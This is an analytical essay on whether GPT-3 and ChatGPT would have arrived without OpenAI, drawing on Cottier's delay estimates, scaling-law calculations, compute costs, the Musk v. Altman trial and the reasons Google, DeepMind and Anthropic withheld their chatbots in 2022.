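The main obstacle in Cottier's case studies was access to computing, which cost an average project about 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). Collecting the text cost even less than salaries. He estimates that producing GPT-3's raw data cost about $660,000, and that an average project's total computing cost about 31 times that.

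Expertise was the second obstacle, and the cost of salaries probably understates how large it was. A lab that can afford ten engineers may be unable to find ten who know how to train a model across hundreds of chips. About 40% of the contributors to the projects Cottier studied worked on training infrastructure. A researcher at an AI safety lab told him that universities struggle to hire such engineers and that doctoral students aren't rewarded for this kind of work.

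Nvidia lowered this barrier by publishing the Megatron-LM software, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used. OpenAI had not released the software behind GPT-3, so the labs that followed it depended more on Nvidia than on OpenAI for this part of the work.

An organisation smaller than Google could attempt a large model if it had a sponsor or was willing to spend heavily. BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers organised largely by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with about €3 million of support from state research agencies. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had reportedly raised only $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1, so a training run costing millions was a large commitment.

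### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, formed to replicate GPT-3. It first used chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but these were not enough. CoreWeave, a cloud company that was just starting out, then offered GPUs at no charge because it wanted someone to test its machines and work out what customers would need for training large models. In February 2022, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of GPT-3's size and clearly less capable.

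People who know the project disagree about whether a lack of computing power stopped it. Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that the team could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. CoreWeave had a limited budget, and chips were in short supply. Stella Biderman, another leading member, also said the group was short of computing power, but added that it had done little testing before the run and "probably got a bit lucky". This suggests that a run several times larger might have gone wrong.

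After reading Cottier's doubts, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%. Cottier seems undecided. In one part of his study he is 65% confident that the team could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough computing power, but in another he suspects that Black is overconfident and says only that the chance is above 20%.

There is a third possibility, which nobody at EleutherAI could have known about at the time. In March 2022, DeepMind published new scaling laws that included both model size and the amount of text. With N parameters and D tokens, the loss is

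L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, this gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. The last term is much larger than the middle one, which means OpenAI had trained a very large model on too little text. Cottier calculates that a model with 15 billion parameters and about 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss (1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17) with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute.

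His two estimates of the computing used to train GPT-NeoX-20B are 5.0 × 10²² and 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is between half and nine-tenths of what EleutherAI would have needed to match GPT-3's loss if it had known how to divide computing between model size and training text, and had collected far more text. EleutherAI was aiming for GPT-3's number of parameters, which made matching GPT-3 seem to require more computing than it did.

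GPT-3 persuaded other labs to train large language models, but it also gave them an expensive recipe. A lab starting without it might have found a cheaper one, although there is no evidence that any lab was about to. In judging whether the breakthrough was inevitable, we therefore can't assume that a published example always helps the labs that follow it.

### How much a later match proves

Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that, without OpenAI, a rival would have built a GPT-3-like model by May 2022. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing a crowd of such models in the two years after the GPT-3 paper might be 95%. If it is false, the chance might still be 85%, because in the real world those rivals could follow OpenAI's example. After seeing the models, the probability of the claim should be

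0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

The percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result. Ten labs that all responded to the same paper provide hardly more evidence than one.

Publicity about GPT-3 seems to have sped up other labs' work. Cottier ranks it first among the things that sped up later models, ahead of sponsored computing and free software. The GPT-3 paper got little attention at first, as OpenAI wrote it to avoid hype and did not publish its usual blog post. Interest grew in July 2020, when early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July and peaked in the week of 19 July. China had the highest share of searches and South Korea the second highest, both well ahead of the United States. China's share may mean less than it seems, because the government blocks Google and few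 people there use it.

The timing also suggests imitation. Meta produced OPT-175B in only 78 days, including 33 days of training. Yet nobody announced a GPT-3-like model for a year after the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020. If several labs had already been working on one, at least one of them would probably have announced it within a few months. A year is about what we would expect if most teams started after reading about GPT-3. Naver, for instance, introduced its new supercomputer in October 2020, five months after the paper.

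This argument assumes that labs announce what they build, and Gopher is a serious counterexample. For a year, nothing in the public record indicated that DeepMind had surpassed GPT-3. Another lab could have been close to finishing a similar model in May 2020 and then held it back to add something new. Cottier thinks this is less than 50% likely, because he would have expected such a lab to publish within another six months.

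OpenAI worried about being overtaken. A senior employee told Toby Shevlane, who studied how AI labs share their research, that the company delayed the GPT-3 paper for months and felt great pressure while it waited, because another lab publishing first would have been very damaging. The fear was not borne out, as no such paper appeared.

OpenAI even gave some of the later developers their motive. It offered access to GPT-3 only through its own service, and EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience wanted researchers to be able to examine a similar model directly. Their projects are therefore good evidence of who could train such a model in 2022, but almost no evidence of who would have built one first if OpenAI had not.

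AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI closely. It trained Jurassic-1 on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, and tried to imitate the mix of text described in the GPT-3 paper. The influence of OpenAI on Microsoft and Nvidia is harder to judge because both had been training large models since 2019, and Megatron-Turing NLG continued that work. Still, Cottier doubts that they would have gone from 17 billion parameters to 530 billion if GPT-3 had disappointed.

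Google seems to have needed the most persuading to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, which it did with PaLM, although it had already trained the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT by September 2021. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told him that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent before OpenAI did, but she was not sure it would have been a priority. Google had found the computing power for Meena by January 2020 without trying anything like GPT-3, which fits her account.

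Not all the followers copied OpenAI's method, however. Tsinghua's GLM-130B learned by filling in missing passages as well as by continuing text, which combines BERT's approach with GPT-3's. Cottier's best guess is that it was more capable than GPT-3, though he relied on three tests that its developers had chosen. This supports the idea that a somewhat different kind of model could have reached a similar level of ability.

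### DeepMind's earlier start

Work that began before the GPT-3 paper is much better evidence, because a lab that would never have built such a model without OpenAI is unlikely to have been working towards one. Suppose the chance of finding such work is 50% if the claim about rivals is true and 20% if it is false. Even odds would then rise to 71%, compared with 53% for the later models. (These numbers are invented as well.)

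DeepMind is the best example of a lab that started to scale up language models for its own reasons, at least several months before the GPT-3 paper. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that his colleagues began this work soon after he joined in October 2019. They wanted models that could communicate with people, for research on using AI systems to help humans supervise other AI systems. This early start would also have made it easier for DeepMind to produce Gopher only seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

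Irving also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He did not specify whether he meant the paper, the publicity in July or something DeepMind had heard earlier. Employees of leading labs have told Cottier that news of unpublished work sometimes travels between labs. The Gopher paper credits GPT-3 as an inspiration. So DeepMind would probably have trained larger language models without GPT-3, but perhaps not one with 280 billion parameters, and perhaps not in 2020. A lab that starts early can still stay at 10 or 20 billion parameters for years, particularly if the people in charge of its computers are not yet convinced of the value of larger models.

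Irving had also come to DeepMind from OpenAI. How much this matters depends on what we remove from history. If we remove only the GPT-3 paper, Irving is still at DeepMind, the work has begun, and Gopher or a smaller version of it seems likely to follow. Cottier guesses a delay of about six months in this case. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Irving might have stayed at Google, where he had worked before, but neither he nor his colleagues would have seen GPT-2. If OpenAI's researchers were missing too, DeepMind would have lacked one of the people behind its early start, and T5 and Meena would be the best evidence that others were working toward a comparable model.

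## OpenAI's decision to scale, and how long others would have taken without it

Google and DeepMind had the computers, the staff and most of the knowledge they needed to build GPT-3, but OpenAI built it first. People who think the breakthrough depended on OpenAI argue that someone had to believe a far larger model would be worth the money before anyone could prove it, and that hardly anyone outside OpenAI did.

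The best-known version of this argument is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) by Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer. The hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, training larger versions on more data will produce more sophisticated behaviour without new ideas. Gwern thought OpenAI's leaders believed this and DeepMind's did not. In his reading, DeepMind expected to need many separate algorithms, each doing the job of some part of the brain, and used its computers to search for them. A giant next-word predictor had no obvious place in that plan. He considered Google Brain, Google's own AI lab, too focused on products to spend heavily on something so speculative.

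Money was probably not the obstacle. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Gwern compares this with OpenAI's estimate of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. By that estimate, DeepMind had used about half as much compute on Go by 2017 as GPT-3 took, more than two years before the GPT-3 paper. This fits the finding in Cottier's Rethink Priorities study that Google and DeepMind had the resources and lacked only the insight.

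Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, later made a similar admission. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a recording of a talk he gave that December, he says Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper, didn't take the paper very seriously and didn't necessarily pay for more computing to scale it up. The remark is more believable because it is unflattering to his company. But he was looking back over eight years, and his account is too broad to explain everything Google did. Before GPT-3 appeared, Google had trained its chatbot Meena with more than a third as much compute as GPT-3 used, so it was willing to pay for a very large training run when it liked the idea.

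### How long the disbelief lasted

Gwern also offered a test of his claim. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that nobody had announced a new model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, not counting models that use only some of their parameters for each word. He took this as a sign that other labs still did not believe in scaling, and thought it unlikely that many would change their minds.

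Gwern was wrong about that. DeepMind began training its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher within weeks of his note and kept it secret for a year. By May 2022, when he wrote a follow-up, several organisations had their own versions of GPT-3, and he described DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritising scaling.

This does not refute his account of the period before GPT-3, because GPT-3 may have been what changed their minds. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote after the war that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could work. Wiener thought a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. If the same was true of GPT-3, rivals needed little more than the news that it existed. They could have followed quickly even if they would have taken a long time to start on their own.

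Even Gwern, an enthusiast for scaling, had doubts in early 2020. He had expected OpenAI's next model to have closer to 100 billion parameters. He also thought the results of Meena, T5, Turing-NLG and others suggested that the gains from scale were starting to shrink, and that going beyond 100 billion might be hard to justify.

### What OpenAI could predict before GPT-3

OpenAI's researchers had measurements to support their belief. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law for training compute alongside those for model size and data. With C for compute in petaflop/s-days, it is

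L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The formula assumes that a lab divides its compute optimally between model size and the amount of training text, and that it trains on small batches of text, adjusting the parameters after each one. Larger batches shorten training but use more compute in total. At the batch size Kaplan and colleagues used for their recommendations, a real run needs about twice the compute given by the formula.

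Their largest models took roughly 10 petaflop/s-days by this measure, for which the predicted loss is

(3.1 × 10⁸ / 10)^0.050 ≈ 2.37

With 100 petaflop/s-days, the predicted loss is 2.11. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89.

| Compute in the formula (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
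| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

The last column turns the loss back into a probability (strictly, a geometric mean over all the tokens).

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text, because larger models learn more from each token. For GPT-3's budget, their formulas give about 310 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. OpenAI followed the advice to favor model size, but less strongly, choosing 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

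GPT-3 corresponds to about 1,800 petaflop/s-days in the formula and a typical probability of 16%. Raising that probability from 9% to 16% would not by itself have justified spending millions of dollars, so the case for GPT-3 needed a second step. Brown and colleagues argued that to pick up a task from a prompt, a model must have absorbed many skills during training, and that a larger model can absorb more. They thought it plausible that the ability to pick up tasks would grow with scale as strongly as the loss fell, and they trained eight models of different sizes to test this.

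OpenAI was therefore betting both that the loss would keep falling and that a lower loss would make the model much better at new tasks. It had a formula for the first, but its evidence for the second was mainly GPT-2's weak results. Kaplan and colleagues had written that smooth improvements in the loss might hide seemingly sudden changes in ability, but that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss helped with real tasks.

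Even the first bet was riskier than the straight lines suggest. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at large enough scale. The amount of training text they recommended grows so slowly with compute that the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point. But they put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction, so the laws could have failed at 1,000 petaflop/s-days, which is less compute than the full-size GPT-3 used.

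Some researchers thought the returns from scaling were already too small. Brown and colleagues quote a paper from early 2020 about LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage. Turing-NLG had about twice as many parameters as Nvidia's Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5% better. The critics concluded that expanding hardware and data sets by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record from 68% to 76% without any examples in its prompt, and to 86% with examples. A manager at Microsoft or Google who read the critics in spring 2020 would have had a defensible reason not to pay for the next model.

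Rivals also had little time to use OpenAI's scaling laws. All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also worked on GPT-3, and if Cottier's guess is right that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, OpenAI had the model before it published the laws. The GPT-3 paper came out only four months after the laws did, which is too short a time for other labs' inaction to show that they doubted scaling. Their failure to act on Baidu's study, which had been public since 2017, is better evidence that they did.

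### A big computer and the money for it

OpenAI could commit an unusually large share of a small organisation to one idea. Cottier estimates in the Rethink Priorities summary that GPT-3 had a core team of 25 people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that having less computing power than its rivals helped the company stay small and focused. But even a small team needed an expensive computer, and court records from 2026 show how OpenAI's leaders argued about paying for one.

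Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. He later sued the company, Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on the substance of his claims (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Most of the witnesses had money or reputations at stake, so emails from the time are better evidence than their testimony, but both sides agreed that AI would be extremely expensive.

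In 2017 an OpenAI system beat a top player of the video game Dota 2. Altman testified that Musk responded by saying they had to find far more capital. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the jury that the win started the discussion about forming a for-profit company, because progress in AI required "a big computer". The system was trained by reinforcement learning and did not use a language model. OpenAI's leaders therefore wanted to scale up before GPT-1 existed, and applied the idea to language later.

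Musk, however, wrote in a 2018 email that O'Brien quotes that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." According to Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), Sutskever testified that Musk told the company in 2018 it had no chance of success, because of the computing power it would need. Musk left the board that year, after OpenAI's other leaders had refused his attempt to make it part of his car company, Tesla.

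Musk's figure was far too high for GPT-3. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total. Cottier estimates that all the computing for GPT-3, including experiments, cost $49 million, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. The donations could probably have paid for that, but they also had to cover several years of salaries and OpenAI's other work, and they would have left little for a larger successor.

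In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Microsoft also gave OpenAI large discounts on computing. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a GPU cluster that Microsoft provided, so the partnership contributed directly to the model, whether or not OpenAI could have used donations to buy the same machines elsewhere.

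Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that his company took the risk of sponsoring OpenAI when nobody else was willing to. If that is true, the breakthrough depended on Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, supported part of this account, telling the jury that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. In an internal email quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Scott called himself "highly skeptical" that a breakthrough in general AI was imminent.

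The same emails weaken Nadella's claim to have been the only willing sponsor. They show that Microsoft acted partly because it feared losing out to Amazon's cloud business, so its executives evidently thought another large company might want OpenAI as a customer. Microsoft also wanted to catch up with Google in AI, which was an ordinary commercial reason to invest. A sponsor could think that a customer with huge computing needs and some chance of success was worth a billion dollars without believing in the scaling hypothesis.

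### Whether the belief needed OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao argues in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that scaling was a choice, not a law of nature. The record from 2018 to 2020 supports her. OpenAI's formulas estimated what a larger model would achieve, but they did not oblige anyone to build it, and competent people argued for other directions. Brin gives her position some support from an unexpected side. In the Stanford talk, he says that better algorithms have contributed more to AI over the past decade than larger computers and data sets have. (The two are hard to separate, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithms help much more in large models than in small ones.)

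Even if OpenAI chose freely to scale, somebody else might have been about to make the same choice. Hao's argument shows that the breakthrough depended on OpenAI only if nobody else would have made that choice for a long time.

One reason to doubt that premise is that the people who believed in scaling could change jobs. Brin credits OpenAI's success partly to "our people like Ilya", who had left Google. Dario Amodei, who led much of the scaling work, had seen speech recognition improve with scale at Baidu. In 2021 he, Kaplan, Brown and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Anthropic, where they continued the same line of research. By then, however, they could show investors GPT-3, so the move is better evidence that they could do this work elsewhere than that anyone else would have paid for it in 2018.

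Employing someone who believed in scaling was not enough, either. Gwern's short list of people who had long expected scaling to work includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. If Gwern is right about Legg, he is partly wrong about DeepMind, which had a believer in scaling near the top from the beginning. Yet DeepMind did not build GPT-3. Google had Sutskever until 2015, and Shazeer and colleagues wrote there in 2017 that they wanted to train a model with a trillion parameters. Researchers at a large company have to compete with many other projects for its computers, whereas at OpenAI people who believed in scaling controlled the budget.

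Gwern suggests another reason why OpenAI bet on scaling and DeepMind did not. DeepMind had Google's money, many more researchers and a plan it was happy with, so it had no need to gamble. OpenAI had little to lose if scaling failed, because it could not have won by following DeepMind's approach with fewer people. This makes the decision look less like a rare insight and more like what any ambitious lab in second place might do. But few such labs existed in 2019, and a billion-dollar sponsor was hard to find.

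OpenAI's origins are the other reason for doubt, because its founders created it partly out of fear that Google would develop AI first. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Musk later testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with nobody to counterbalance it, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

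If Altman and Musk had never met, Google would have been just as strong, and other rich people might have worried about it too. Some organisation like OpenAI could well have appeared a few years later, though it is less clear that it would have bet on language models. Fear of Google could also discourage rivals, and by 2018 it had led Musk to believe that OpenAI was hopeless.

### Cottier's estimate of eleven months

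Cottier seems to be the only person who has published a calculation of how long the doubters would have taken. He asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 if someone had asked them just before the GPT-3 paper came out, and combined three answers.

Cottier based his first estimate on Epoch AI's charts of the compute used for notable AI systems over time. The average trend reaches GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. He gave this estimate a weight of only 30%, because a record-breaking model is by definition not average.

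Cottier's second answer accounts for models often using about ten times as much compute as the trend would suggest. Meena, for example, used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP when the trend was at about 10²². He therefore calculated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. He thought this answer was the closest to what he wanted to know and gave it a weight of 50%.

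The third came from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. The researcher told him that GPT-3 had probably led other labs to go in the same direction about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

| Method | Expected date | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| Trend, allowing for models ten times above it | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
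| One researcher's opinion | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is

0.30 × 25 + 0.50 × 2 + 0.20 × 12 = 10.9 months

so Cottier concludes that GPT-3 came about 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than its rivals.

The interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. Cottier allowed an error of about ten months in either direction for each answer. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error in the average is

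10 × √(0.30² + 0.50² + 0.20²) ≈ 6.2 months

which gives his range of 5 to 17. But the first two answers use the same charts, so a fault in the charts would affect both. If all three errors moved together, the range would be 1 to 21 months. Cottier says himself that the interval should be wider for this reason.

Averaging also hides how much the answers disagree. Two months is very different from 25 months, and the truth need not lie between them. If instead one of the three methods is right, and the weights are the chances of each being right, the 90% range runs from about −6 to 31 months, where a negative number means that GPT-3 came later than experts would have expected. On this assumption, GPT-3 could have been right on time or more than two years early.

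The weights are also a matter of judgement. Equal weights would give 13 months, and moving 20 percentage points from the second method to the first would give 15 or 16. The result depends mostly on how unusual a model has to be before it counts as a surprise, and one of Cottier's examples shows how hard that is to decide. Google's 2016 translation system used about 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 350 times the trend and several times what OpenAI probably used for GPT-2 three years later. Cottier set it aside as too extreme to shape anyone's expectations, but it is still a good reason to think that Google would go far beyond the trend when it could see a use for the resulting system.

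A more basic difficulty is that experts' surprise at GPT-3 does not show how long other labs would have taken to build a similar model. Experts could have been surprised even if another lab was a month from finishing one. They could also have expected GPT-3 when it came only because they knew that OpenAI would probably follow GPT-2 with a larger model. The charts include OpenAI's own models, so they cannot show the trend without the company. Only the researcher's remark is directly about what other labs would have done, and it is one person's impression.

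Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months sooner than it did. Measured from that earlier date, GPT-3 was 15 months ahead of expectations, which is a better measure of OpenAI's technical lead. The 11 months measured from actual publication better reflect how early the rest of the world found out.

### Two estimates of six months

Cottier's two other estimates are easy to confuse because both are six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

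In the summary for Rethink Priorities, he estimates that if the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers had stayed unpublished, another lab would have either built a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it about six months later. The estimate is for whichever came first. The laws were much easier to find, since other researchers had already published similar ones. A lab that rediscovered them would still have had to decide to spend the money, find the chips and train the model.

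The other six-month figure is Cottier's best guess at how much knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models. He could not tell whether the paper, the publicity or private information caused the speedup. This estimate covers only those two labs, whereas any lab in the world could have made the rediscovery.

| Cottier's estimate | Central value | 90% interval | What it leaves in place |
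|---|---|---|---|
| How early GPT-3 was compared with expectations | 11 months | 5–17 months | Everything, since it measures surprise |
| Time to rediscovery without the papers | 6 months | 1–18 months | OpenAI, its staff and GPT-2 |
| How much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1–18 months | OpenAI, its staff and GPT-2 |

DeepMind began working on large models before the GPT-3 paper, which makes a six-month delay more plausible. But both estimates are judgements, and their intervals are wide enough to include almost no delay and a delay of a year and a half.

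The models that rivals published before GPT-3 allow a rough check. Megatron-LM had 8 billion parameters in September 2019, and Turing-NLG had 17 billion five months later. If other labs had continued to grow their models at that pace, they would have gone from 17 billion to 175 billion in

5 × ln(175/17) / ln(17/8) ≈ 15.5 months

or by about June 2021, a year after GPT-3. Two models make a very poor trend, and the number of parameters is not the same as ability. The calculation does show that labs could have reached GPT-3's size without believing in the scaling hypothesis, as long as each new model was useful enough to justify a somewhat larger one. The critics who thought Turing-NLG's gains were disappointing are a reminder that they might have stopped instead.

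### If OpenAI had never existed

None of these estimates covers a world without OpenAI. Cottier either imagines a publication removed or measures how surprising it was, and leaves the rest of the company's work in place. Removing OpenAI entirely would be a much larger change, because Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG both built on GPT-2, directly or indirectly. Those models would have needed a different starting point, perhaps Google's transformer that wrote Wikipedia articles. Labs might also have continued with BERT and T5.

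The delay would therefore probably have been longer than in the cases Cottier considered, unless OpenAI's researchers had found an equally generous employer. It is hard to say how much longer, but falling prices set a loose limit, because people need less conviction to try something cheap. At the rate hardware has been improving, GPT-3's final training run would have cost about $1 million by 2026 even without better methods, and a large company can spend that much on an idea most of its managers doubt. The limit is loose because people can ignore a cheap idea for years, as Baidu's curves and BlueGene/L's unused capacity show.

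Informal guesses about the delay vary widely. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant guessed that something like ChatGPT would have come three to seven years later if OpenAI had not decided to scale up GPT-2 and invest in human-feedback training, but called the number only a rough impression. Another thought Google and others had been about six months from releasing their own chatbots. Both guesses could be right because they concern different scenarios. By late 2022, Google had seen GPT-3 and had already trained large conversational models, so it only had to release one. If OpenAI had never scaled up GPT-2, Google would first have needed a reason to build such models.

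## Why OpenAI released a popular chatbot first, and what that changed

In 2022, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic all had working chatbots that they kept from the public. Meta put two systems online that year and took one down after three days. Inventing a chatbot takes computers and ideas, but to release one, a company also has to accept that it will sometimes produce false or offensive statements for a large audience. The company best equipped to invent a chatbot may also have the most to lose by releasing it.

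| System | Developer | Date | Parameters (billions) | Who could use it by the end of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 (paper) | 137 | People in a Google test |
| Claude (early version) | Anthropic | Summer 2022 (trained) | Unpublished | Not the public |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | 175 | Adults in the United States |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | 70 | Paid study participants |
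| Character.AI | Character.AI | September 2022 | Unpublished | Anyone |
| Galactica | Meta | November 2022 | 120 | Anyone, but only for three days |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | Unpublished | Anyone, free of charge |

### Google's LaMDA

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of next-word predictors built for conversation. Google trained the largest for 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU chips. With a peak speed of 123 trillion operations a second per chip and 56.5% utilisation, the training compute was

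1,024 × 0.565 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 4.985 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or slightly more than GPT-3's. Google then paid people to hold 6,400 conversations with the model and had others judge whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. With these judgements it trained the model to rank its own candidate replies. Further ratings taught it to filter out unsafe replies and to check facts with a search system, a calculator and a translator.

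Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did much less for its safety or the share of its factual claims supported by reliable sources. Extra training improved both, though they remained below human level.

Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* may overrate LaMDA in describing it as the equal of ChatGPT and perhaps better. The article introduces an interview with Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, and Thoppilan and colleagues compared LaMDA mainly with human replies, not with an OpenAI model. They also rewarded interesting conversation, whereas OpenAI trained its models to carry out instructions. LaMDA could have been as good to talk to but less useful for writing a letter or fixing a program.

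Some people at Google wanted to release it. Daniel De Freitas had started the project on the side, helped by what Noam Shazeer called an "army" of colleagues who neglected their day jobs, according to Business Insider (2023). Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined later. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* reports that he wrote a memo predicting that the chatbot, then called Meena, could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. The two men asked Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot, to build it into the Google Assistant and to offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

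The executives' stated reason was that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to Business Insider's summary of the same investigation. A Google spokesperson told the Journal that such prototypes were still far from reliable products safe for the public, Android Police reports. People who worked on the system put more weight on reputation. Shazeer said that large companies weigh the risks against the potential gains when a product "can say anything". Nemade mentions worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started using Nazi slogans almost overnight. Sergey Brin has also said that Google was afraid to release its chatbots.

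Google also had commercial reasons to hold back. A chatbot that condenses many websites into one paragraph sends fewer readers to those websites, and Google was already in a long dispute with publishers. Search Engine Land quotes the Journal on executives who insisted that any such feature must not upset website owners. According to Fortune (2023), the technology offered clearer benefits to Microsoft, which sells office software, than to Google.

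These explanations are compatible. Google's own measurements showed weaknesses in safety and accuracy, and because the company dominated search, it had little reason to overlook them. But if commercial caution was a large part of why Google held LaMDA back, a better safety score alone would not have led the company to release it.

### Sparrow and the first Claude

DeepMind's Sparrow was technically closer to ChatGPT than LaMDA was, because it also used human-feedback training. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. Some participants picked the best of several replies. Others tried to trick the system into breaking a particular rule and reported whether they had succeeded.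 The researchers used these judgements to train one network to predict which reply people would prefer and another to predict whether a reply broke a rule. They then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to give replies that scored well on both.

Sparrow could also search the web and show its evidence. On factual questions, participants judged its answers plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third as often as with the original model. Glaese and colleagues warned that their training could make some social biases worse even as it reduced rule-breaking.

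DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) calls Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". Geoffrey Irving, who had joined DeepMind to work on models that talk to people, told VentureBeat the lab had not deployed it because of "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He also said DeepMind was not close to business uses.

Google and DeepMind said they were waiting because their chatbots were not good enough, but Anthropic had a different reason. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training the first Claude, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered far more powerful than any chatbot he had seen. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei chose to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build larger and possibly more dangerous systems.

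Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The account comes from Anthropic, which advertises its caution, and it makes the company look good. But the delay gave a competitor the consumer market, which would be an expensive way to appear careful. Anthropic did not publish the abilities of this early version, so it can't be compared with ChatGPT.

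### Meta's two public systems

Meta was less cautious. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, to conversation and put it on a website that any adult in the United States could use. For each message, the program first determined whether to search the internet and whether to retrieve stored notes on earlier conversations, then wrote a reply using whatever it found. Meta also released the model's parameters and code so that other researchers could study it.

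They argued for going public on the grounds that paid workers follow instructions and don't ask for what ordinary users want. A public chatbot collects real requests and complaints, which its developers can use to improve it. They expected some users to be hostile, as Tay's had been, and worked on ways to learn from feedback without learning from sabotage.

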